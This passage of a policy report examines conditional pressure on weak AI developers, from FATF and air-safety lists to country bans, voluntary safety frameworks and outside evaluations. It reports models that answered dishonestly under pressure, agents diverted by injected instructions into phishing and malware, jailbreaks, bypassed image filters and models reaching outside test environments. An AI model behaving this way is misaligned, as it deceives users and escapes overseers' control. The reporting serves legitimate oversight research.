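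It is unknown whether the list has reduced money laundering itself. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, regretted that Morse's book does not test this, and noted that Morse calls the question crucial for further study. Terrorist attacks became fewer and less deadly after countries adopted strong laws, but Morse treats this as only a correlation, because a government worried about terrorism is likely to take many other measures at the same time.

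To address the gap between law and practice, FATF grades effectiveness as well as rules, and its latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, gives effectiveness more weight. But assessors do not fully agree on what an effective system looks like. Reforms can also weaken after a country leaves the list. Myanmar came off in 2016 and is now on the blacklist, and Panama left the grey list but later returned to it.

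A uniform standard also catches countries that are unable, rather than unwilling, to comply. In early 2024, 12 of the 21 countries on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, from the British security think tank RUSI. RUSI objected to punishing poor countries that pose little threat to the financial system. Later that year FATF (2024) changed its entry rules and gave some of the least developed countries two years to improve before being listed. It expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list. A list of AI developers would need a similar allowance for small companies with nobody qualified to run the tests.

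### Air safety lists

Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether foreign aviation regulators, rather than their airlines, meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The standards cover matters such as trained inspectors, licensing and following up known faults. If the regulator falls short, the FAA rates the country Category 2. The country's airlines may then keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The country returns to Category 1 when the FAA finds that its regulator meets the standards.

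India lost its Category 1 rating in January 2014 and regained it in April 2015, after creating new posts for flight inspectors and correcting other faults. Mexico took more than two years to regain its rating, from May 2021 to September 2023, while the FAA gave it technical help and it changed its aviation law. Mexico had also lost and regained the rating in the second half of 2010, so its first repairs had not lasted.

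The EU created its Air Safety List under a 2005 regulation, after crashes that killed many European travellers. The European Commission can ban an airline completely or restrict which aircraft it flies to Europe, and can ban every airline from a country whose regulator is too weak. The regulation sets out the criteria, gives airlines a hearing and lets them apply to come off the list.

In 2007 the EU banned all Indonesian airlines after two fatal crashes in the country. It readmitted Garuda, the national carrier, and three others in 2009, and cleared the last Indonesian airlines in June 2018. Shortly before then, Indonesia's score in ICAO's safety audits had risen from about half of the required items to about 80%. Because the EU readmitted airlines individually, each had a reason to improve without waiting for the whole country.

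Regulators in listed countries therefore did improve on the measures that inspectors use. But no study appears to have isolated either list's effect on accidents, which would be difficult to do. Fatal crashes are rare, and they have become rarer almost everywhere as airlines have bought better aircraft. A country often attracts attention after an unusually bad year, so the following years would probably look better whatever it did. ICAO was also auditing the same countries and publishing their scores. Four months after the EU cleared the last Indonesian airlines, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed 189 people. Investigators traced the crash largely to flight-control software but also found faults in maintenance, so it is weak evidence for or against the EU's decision.

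The FAA's approach could suit Chinese AI developers, who answer mainly to their own regulators. Foreign governments would assess whether those regulators require and check tests for severe risks, but would let the regulators supervise the companies. However, a poor national rating would penalise careful companies along with careless ones. The EU's practice with Garuda offers a way to avoid this.

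### Blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Regulators in several countries have shut out an AI product and let it back after changes. The table shows four cases involving three products.

| Country and product | Demand | What the company changed | Time shut out | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT (2023) | Explain the use of personal data, justify training on it, let people object, keep young children out | Fuller privacy notices, a form for objecting to training, an age check | 4 weeks | Largely, though Italy fined OpenAI in 2024 over its earlier conduct |
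| South Korea, DeepSeek (2025) | Follow privacy law and stop sending data abroad without consent | Korean privacy terms, a way to refuse training on prompts, an end to some transfers | 10 weeks | No public sign of a reversal |
| Malaysia, Grok (2026) | Stop sexualised images of real people and children | Limits on editing photos of real people | 12 days | Doubtful, since testers elsewhere soon got round the limits |
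| Indonesia, Grok (2026) | The same | The same limits, with written commitments from X | 3 weeks | Doubtful, for the same reason |

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data on 30 March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The order described what was wrong but gave no full list of remedies. The authority supplied one on 12 April, with most items due by the end of the month, and ChatGPT was back on 28 April. The case fits the idea that clear terms speed up compliance, although the two sides had begun talking before the list appeared.

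One of Italy's demands did concern training. OpenAI had to give a legal basis for using personal data to build its models. It changed the legal basis it relied on and let Europeans object to the use of their data, but it did not have to retrain its existing model. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

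DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on 15 February 2025, on the advice of the country's privacy commission. Existing users could keep using the app, and anyone could still use the website. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts in April, revised its privacy terms and returned to the app stores on 28 April.

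DeepSeek had been much less cooperative with Italy. When the Italian authority asked about its use of personal data in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It is unclear why DeepSeek treated the two countries so differently, but the contrast shows that a regulator's demand has little force if the company is willing to give up the market.

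Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and from generating such images where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. X's changes cannot be attributed to the two blocks alone, because Britain's online safety regulator and California's attorney general had also opened investigations by the time X announced the limits.

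The limits were also unreliable. Later in January, Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States uploaded photos of themselves and their colleagues fully clothed. Grok produced sexualised versions in response to most of their requests, including some where the reporters had told it that the person did not consent. They did not test Grok in Indonesia or Malaysia, so it may have behaved better there.

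### Why the fixes were narrow

Each regulator asked for what its law covered. A privacy authority can demand a lawful reason for collecting data, and a communications ministry can demand the removal of illegal images, but neither usually has the power to ask how a company tests for biological weapons risks. The regulators could also easily check whether a company had complied. Anyone can open a privacy page or request an image, so they would soon have caught a company that ignored the terms.

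The fixes were also cheap, and companies could limit some of them to one country. A developer can show Koreans a different privacy notice at little cost, but training a separate model for Korea would be far more expensive, and a serious test programme covers the model that everyone uses. The product remained largely the same in all these cases. DeepSeek received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index more than a year after it had satisfied South Korea.

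Under the compliance condition, a single country might get a developer to add a filter but not to run a safety testing programme. Suppose access to one market is worth 5 to the developer, an image filter costs 1 and safety testing costs 20. The developer will build the filter to keep the market, but even with perfect enforcement it will give up the market rather than pay for the testing. If five such countries all require the same tests, the developer needs to run them only once to keep access worth 25, so the testing becomes worthwhile. This advantage disappears if each country requires different tests. FATF's single set of standards avoids this problem for money laundering.

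### Could the same method reach training and testing?

Regulators would first need a way to see what a developer does before release. Cloud companies can usually detect large training runs but not safety tests. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a provider would need access to a customer's code and data to check what the customer had trained on or whether it had run a particular evaluation. A developer that trains models in its own data centres would have to disclose even basic facts itself.

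FATF and the FAA deal with hidden conduct by sending inspectors. An AI equivalent would let assessors interview a developer's safety staff, read its records of past tests and repeat a sample of those tests on a model before its release. A regulator could make passing this inspection a condition of market access and publish the standard for passing. The assessors would see trade secrets, so the developer would need to trust them, and a Chinese company is unlikely to trust a team appointed by the US government.

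Inspectors would also have to check developers' practices, not just their documents. The record of the grey list suggests that developers would write safety policies much faster than they would change their practices, and xAI already has a published safety framework but a failing overall grade. One test of effectiveness is whether an evaluation has ever led the developer to delay a model or add a safeguard. Like convictions for financing terrorism, this measure can mislead, since a developer whose models are harmless would have no reason to delay them. Inspectors could reduce this problem by planting a known hazard in a test model and checking whether the developer's own evaluations find it.

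A public list of careless developers would have less force than the grey list unless other companies had a reason to use it. Banks avoid listed countries partly because they could be fined for serving a criminal. Cloud companies, app stores and insurers mostly face no such penalty for dealing with a developer that skips its safety tests. Governments could create such a penalty, and some proposals for a club of chip-supplying countries borrow this idea from financial regulation. Heim and colleagues stressed that several countries would have to adopt such oversight together, or developers would move their work to places with weaker rules.

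Open-weight models also limit what exclusion can achieve. South Korea's suspension of the DeepSeek app put pressure on the company's business, but throughout the suspension anyone there could still download DeepSeek's models from elsewhere and run them.

The European Union comes closest to having the necessary powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for severe risks. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, restrict the model, or order its withdrawal from the market. These powers began to apply only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how companies respond. The threat should matter most to Mistral, which is based in France and has many European customers. It should matter somewhat less to xAI, which has a large business in the United States, and least to DeepSeek, whose customers are mostly in China.

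## What did voluntary safety commitments change at the weakest developers?

In May 2024 sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the following February. Neither government set a penalty for breaking the promise. Most of the companies published something. Three of the sixteen now rank among the weakest developers. Two of these, Mistral and Z.ai, had still not published a framework by June 2026. The third, xAI, published its framework in full and about a week later released a model that exceeded one of the framework's limits.

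### What the companies promised in Seoul

The promise was part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the two governments announced at an AI summit in South Korea. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists signatories including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Each promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

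Under its framework, a company would assess its models for severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and say which safeguards would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could do that, it would not develop or release the model. The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to report publicly on their progress.

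This demand was better than most because it specified an act and a date, and anyone could see whether a document had appeared. That is much of what Schelling thought a compellent threat needs. But no threat backed the demand. The commitments were explicitly voluntary, with no inspector or penalty, and companies could change their approach later as long as they publicly explained why.

Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). There was already some reason to doubt that voluntary agreements were enough. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four large developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release, but Politico found in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that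 access.

Companies that missed the Paris deadline faced no formal consequences. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists its last update as 7 February 2025, three days before the frameworks were due, when officials added newer signatories. Political attention had also shifted. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Companies therefore got good publicity for signing and kept it whatever they did next, which made the arrangement closer to unconditional engagement than to a bargain.

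### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined the original sixteen: Magic, NVIDIA, 01.AI and MiniMax. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so twelve of the twenty companies had kept their commitment to publish one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

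The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai had not published a framework by 3 June 2026, more than two years after they signed. Its index does not cover the other four. Two of those four have less reason to write one, because Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff shortly before the Seoul summit and 01.AI stopped training the largest models in early 2025.

The deadline does seem to have prompted companies in the middle of the field to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so they had to do little more to keep the promise. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks between 3 and 10 February 2025, when no law yet required them to.

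The frameworks they published varied widely. METR looked for nine elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Six of the twelve frameworks had all nine. xAI's had six. Cohere's had four and set no capability thresholds, even though these were central to the Seoul text. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a vague threshold counted the same as a precise one.

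The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, judged the documents more harshly nine days after the deadline. In its Seoul tracker, it concluded that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Mistral and xAI but also Meta, which had published a framework on time, so the figure doesn't only count companies that missed the deadline. The grades are one campaigning group's opinion, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers repeated the group's criticism that nearly all the risk thresholds were vague.

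### How well companies kept an earlier promise

The most careful study of whether AI companies keep such promises covers an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. These covered subjects such as safety testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies. A company got a point only if it had itself published evidence, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described.

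The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

The study measures what the public can confirm, which may be much less than what companies do, so a score of zero does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some signatories barely develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

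The six signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Membership might have improved their conduct, but the Forum's admission rules probably also selected companies that were already more careful. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the commitments, so they could not tell how much the commitments had changed the companies.

No Chinese developer signed the White House commitments, and neither did xAI or Mistral, so the study provides little direct evidence about the weakest companies. It shows that large American companies, with governments and journalists watching, could publicly document only about half of what they had promised.

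The problem was partly how the commitments were written. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the industry's existing frontier, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have signed it without taking on any obligations. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the kind of company signing them, and publicly verifiable. The Seoul commitments were easier to verify because it is easy to notice when a company has not published a promised document.

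### xAI broke its own limit

xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), an article for the Midas Project, described it as largely placeholders. The draft promised a revised version within three months, and xAI missed that date too. In July 2025 it released a new flagship model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless", as Fortune (2025) reported. Within a week of the release, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

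xAI published the full framework on 20 August 2025, six months late. It was more specific than most because it set two numerical conditions for releasing a model (xAI, 2025). The first required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The second was lax, requiring only that the model give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model states when asked neutrally with what it states under pressure.

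About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. The framework made no such exception. Gallagher also pointed out that losing control of a model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a rate of 49%. The limit may have begun to influence development, or xAI may have trained the model with that test in mind.

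xAI then fell from fourth place to seventh, and from a D to an F, in the Future of Life Institute's index. The reviewers found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, no audit or oversight body, and nobody with defined authority to decide.

The fall may exaggerate how much xAI's practices worsened. The institute added two indicators to this edition, on serious incidents and on military use, and xAI had a bad record on incidents after the Grok image scandal. But xAI also became less open, since it did not answer this survey after answering the previous ones. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies.

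### Mistral was never isolated

Mistral scored lowest of the nine companies in the index, although it has had plenty of official goodwill and has signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Just before the Paris summit, where its framework was due, President Emmanuel Macron urged the French on television to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The company is also seeking defence partnerships.

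This is evidence against unconditional engagement, but it does not show that engagement made Mistral worse, because the company had no grade in the previous edition to compare against. Nobody appears to have made support for Mistral depend on a framework, so the case does not show how the company would respond to such a condition.

Mistral and the other companies that made the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework by a fixed date, whether or not they had a frontier model at the time. The commitments define a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. Mistral's models trail the leaders', so it could argue that the commitments hardly apply to it, but that argument doesn't cover the promise to publish.

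A developer may have a safety framework that the public cannot see. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU code commit to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). This commitment covers models that could pose systemic risks, meaning severe and large-scale harm. Signatories must show the framework to the European Commission's AI Office, but they do not have to publish it in full.

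| Developer | Signed Seoul commitments | Signed EU code | Public framework by June 2026 | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | F |

Among these companies, signing a safety commitment is a poor predictor of conduct. Meta refused to sign the EU code, which it thought would hold back AI in Europe, and then rose two places in the index with a more detailed framework. Alibaba Cloud signed neither document and outscored both xAI and Mistral, even though the index gives some credit for signing.

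### The leaders weakened their own promises

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model became dangerous before the necessary safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which METR's list of the policy's versions dates to February 2026. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing.

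The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar changes at other developers. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also retreated. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had weakened safety frameworks across the industry.

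Anthropic had reasons for changing its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but a company has a motive not to find a dangerous capability if its own promise would make that finding ruinous. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost.

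Leading developers have also loosely interpreted commitments that they kept in place. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability. The same month Google released an upgraded reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on one difficult test. The model that Google said it ran on scored 31.1%. Google cited the older model's safety evaluations, although its framework called for new ones after a material gain in performance. It later said that it had done further tests.

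All this makes it harder to get the weakest developers to improve. A government cannot easily ask xAI to promise a pause that Anthropic has abandoned, and Mistral can see that a company may drop its main commitment and still rank first. The Seoul commitments did not prevent Anthropic's change. Companies agreed not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not contain, but each could revise its approach if it gave its reasons.

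When leaders make their restraint depend on competitors, one laggard can make them much less likely to hold back. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader will hold back a dangerous model only if all eight of its competitors keep comparable safeguards. Seven each have a 90% chance of doing so, and the eighth, a laggard, has a 30% chance. If these chances are independent, the leader has a 14% chance of holding back. Raising the laggard's chance to 90% would triple that to 43%. Real clauses are looser and usually concern rivals whose models are dangerous enough to matter. By this reasoning, xAI's conduct is much more likely than Mistral's to release a leader from its promise, so there is more to gain from improving xAI's conduct.

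Conditional promises could in principle help if each company knew that its own caution would bring caution from the others, but one company still has to go first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that all three made their support conditional on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that outsiders could verify. None of the three has said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

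### Did the law do the work?

Laws with similar aims came into force during the same period, and they may explain more of the published frameworks than the Seoul commitments do. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. In Europe, duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

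The versions of xAI's framework follow these dates closely.

| Date of framework | What it contained | Nearest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (draft) | Mostly placeholders | Seoul commitments, 10 February 2025 |
| 20 August 2025 | Numerical limits on dangerous and dishonest answers | EU duties began on 2 August 2025 |
| 30 December 2025 | The same limits, more detail on security, and a statement that it complied with SB 53 | SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 |
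| 30 June 2026 | Four areas of risk and a yearly assessment, in the EU code's terms, with no numerical limits | EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |

xAI wrote least when it had only its word to keep. In the December version, xAI (2025) adopted California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, where its own had started at 100 deaths. In the June version, xAI (2026) cited the EU code as the source of its risk areas. August 2025 is harder to read, because the framework also followed the criticism of Grok 4.

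The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on OpenAI's account of how it met the code two days before enforcement began.

Mistral and Z.ai, the two lagging signatories that published nothing, also fit this explanation. SB 53 applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with an enormous amount of computing power. As far as outsiders can tell, neither Mistral nor Z.ai has trained such a model. This comparison covers only three companies, which differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a legal duty to publish had more effect than a promise.

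The law cannot easily explain the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon issued in February 2025, although all three knew that European rules were coming. Voluntary frameworks also gave legislators something to build on. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, noted that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account.

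However, making companies obey rules they wrote themselves gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher found this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Only the vaguer document was enforceable under SB 53. xAI kept its numerical limits when SB 53 took effect but later left them out of the version of its policy it wrote for Europe. This is odd, because signatories to the EU code are supposed to set measurable risk tiers. xAI may have given the numbers to the AI Office privately, but outsiders can no longer catch a breach as they did with Grok Code Fast 1.

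Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, like the one that writes US accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the Trump administration, considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to define good practice. Both could be right about different companies. Flexible rules suit a developer trying to find out what works, but they let an unwilling one comply without improving its safety practices.

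The European penalties are also much larger. A violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million, while the European Commission can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, that would be €150 million. If xAI responds to costs, as its record suggests, the European rules should influence it more than SB 53.

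So far the Commission's best-known enquiries concern companies at the top of the index. Its rules faced their first enforcement test in October 2026, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The next month, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Companies that disclose more give a regulator more to ask about, so a laggard could escape attention by staying silent. The AI Office also still depends partly on developers' own criteria for what counts as safe, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would give officials another source of information.

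### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, the chip maker NVIDIA, and two with weaker safety records, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign. The accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside their test environments.

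It asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
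3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually make its measures mandatory. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters the companies should police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

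The accord calls for an audit and a body with oversight, much of what the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found missing at SpaceXAI three months earlier. Meta's framework also had no audit mechanism and gave the company's board no power over model releases. Outsiders could check whether each company appoints an auditor and a board committee, just as they could check whether a framework had appeared by February 2025. They would have more trouble judging the auditor's findings, because the reports go to the company's own board. Musk controls SpaceXAI, so the arrangement's value there depends heavily on how independent the committee is allowed to be.

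## Can evaluations, model access and partnerships be offered on safety conditions?

Leading AI companies and independent evaluators can offer a developer with weak safety practices outside testing, access to stronger models or a place in a joint body. They could require better safety practices in return, but so far they mostly have not. Outside testing is the easiest to offer on this condition, but the developers with the weakest practices have the least reason to want it. Companies and governments restrict access to the strongest models mainly according to who owns the company seeking access and what it will do with them, so a developer can't earn access by testing its own models more carefully.

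### Would a laggard want to be tested?

Outside testers may find faults that a developer's own staff have missed, and a good result can reassure customers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason for outside evaluation, which applies mostly to leading companies. These companies cannot publish all the evidence behind their safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious users or reveal trade secrets. An evaluator who has seen that evidence can tell the public whether it supports the company's conclusions.

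Money is rarely the obstacle to an evaluation. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the nonprofit accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models. The larger drawback for a developer with weak safety practices is that the results may be bad.

Sellers can have good reason to disclose even a bad result, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981. Suppose four developers' products deserve safety scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20, and testing is free. Without any results, buyers assume each product scores the average, 50, so the developers at 80 and 60 gain by publishing theirs. Buyers should then assume that a product with no published result scores about 30, so the developer at 40 publishes too, and only the worst stays silent.

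Suppose 60% of buyers ignore silence and assume that any untested product scores 50, while the other 40% assume it scores 30. The developer whose product would score 40 gets an average rating of 42 (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30) by saying nothing, so it avoids the test.

The market for AI looks more like this second case. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. It wrote 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and neither company took part. Google and Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the pilot that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. None of the five laggards did, though METR may not have asked all of them.

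METR let companies leave that pilot silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. This probably made recruiting easier, but it also weakened the pressure to take part, because the public could not tell a company that had left from one that had never joined.

A large customer could restore the pressure by treating every untested model as if it had failed. The laggard would then need to have its model tested to win that customer's business, which it already wants. DeepSeek responded to a mild form of this pressure in 2025, when it submitted a paper on its R1 model to the journal *Nature* and added safety information after reviewers commented. Few other journals could offer the same prestige, and adding the information required little of DeepSeek.

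### Testing without consent

Nobody needs DeepSeek's permission to test its open-weight models, and testers can attack them on their own computers as often as they like.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. Some tests used agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software. Those built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's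 refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Those are large differences, but this kind of testing can begin only after release, when nobody can recall the weights. It also reveals little about the developer's own testing, or whether anyone there could have delayed the model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, has pointed out that testing only a model can miss the effect of the software around it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A business that adds good filters to a DeepSeek model could run a safer product than CAISI's figures suggest.

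CAISI's evaluation also gave DeepSeek little incentive to improve. It listed no steps that would earn DeepSeek a better reception. It also compared prices and how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek's managers could reasonably conclude that a safer model would get similar treatment.

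To influence DeepSeek, a tester could borrow a practice from computer security and send its findings to the company privately, wait a fixed time, and then publish them along with what the company had fixed. DeepSeek could not repair copies already downloaded, but it could improve the next version. The offer would matter to DeepSeek only if buyers read the results. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but most of that growth came before CAISI published its tests, so the figure does not show whether buyers would ignore them.

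xAI keeps the weights of its leading models private. Outsiders can still test those models through ordinary accounts, as Reuters reporters did with Grok's image editing, but they need xAI's cooperation to examine a model before release.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He called on governments to require the same of other leading developers.

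Six METR employees had begun work at Anthropic by mid-October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. One of the four, Apollo Research, will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but judged that the access fell short of Altman's promise.

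| Arrangement | Access | What the company can keep out of public reports | What the evaluator can reveal about omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Their most capable internal models and private information about their use | Any private information about itself | That a redaction matters to the conclusions, in METR's own judgement |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Information in agreed sensitive categories, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depend on it |
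| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot verify | How the omissions limit its conclusions |

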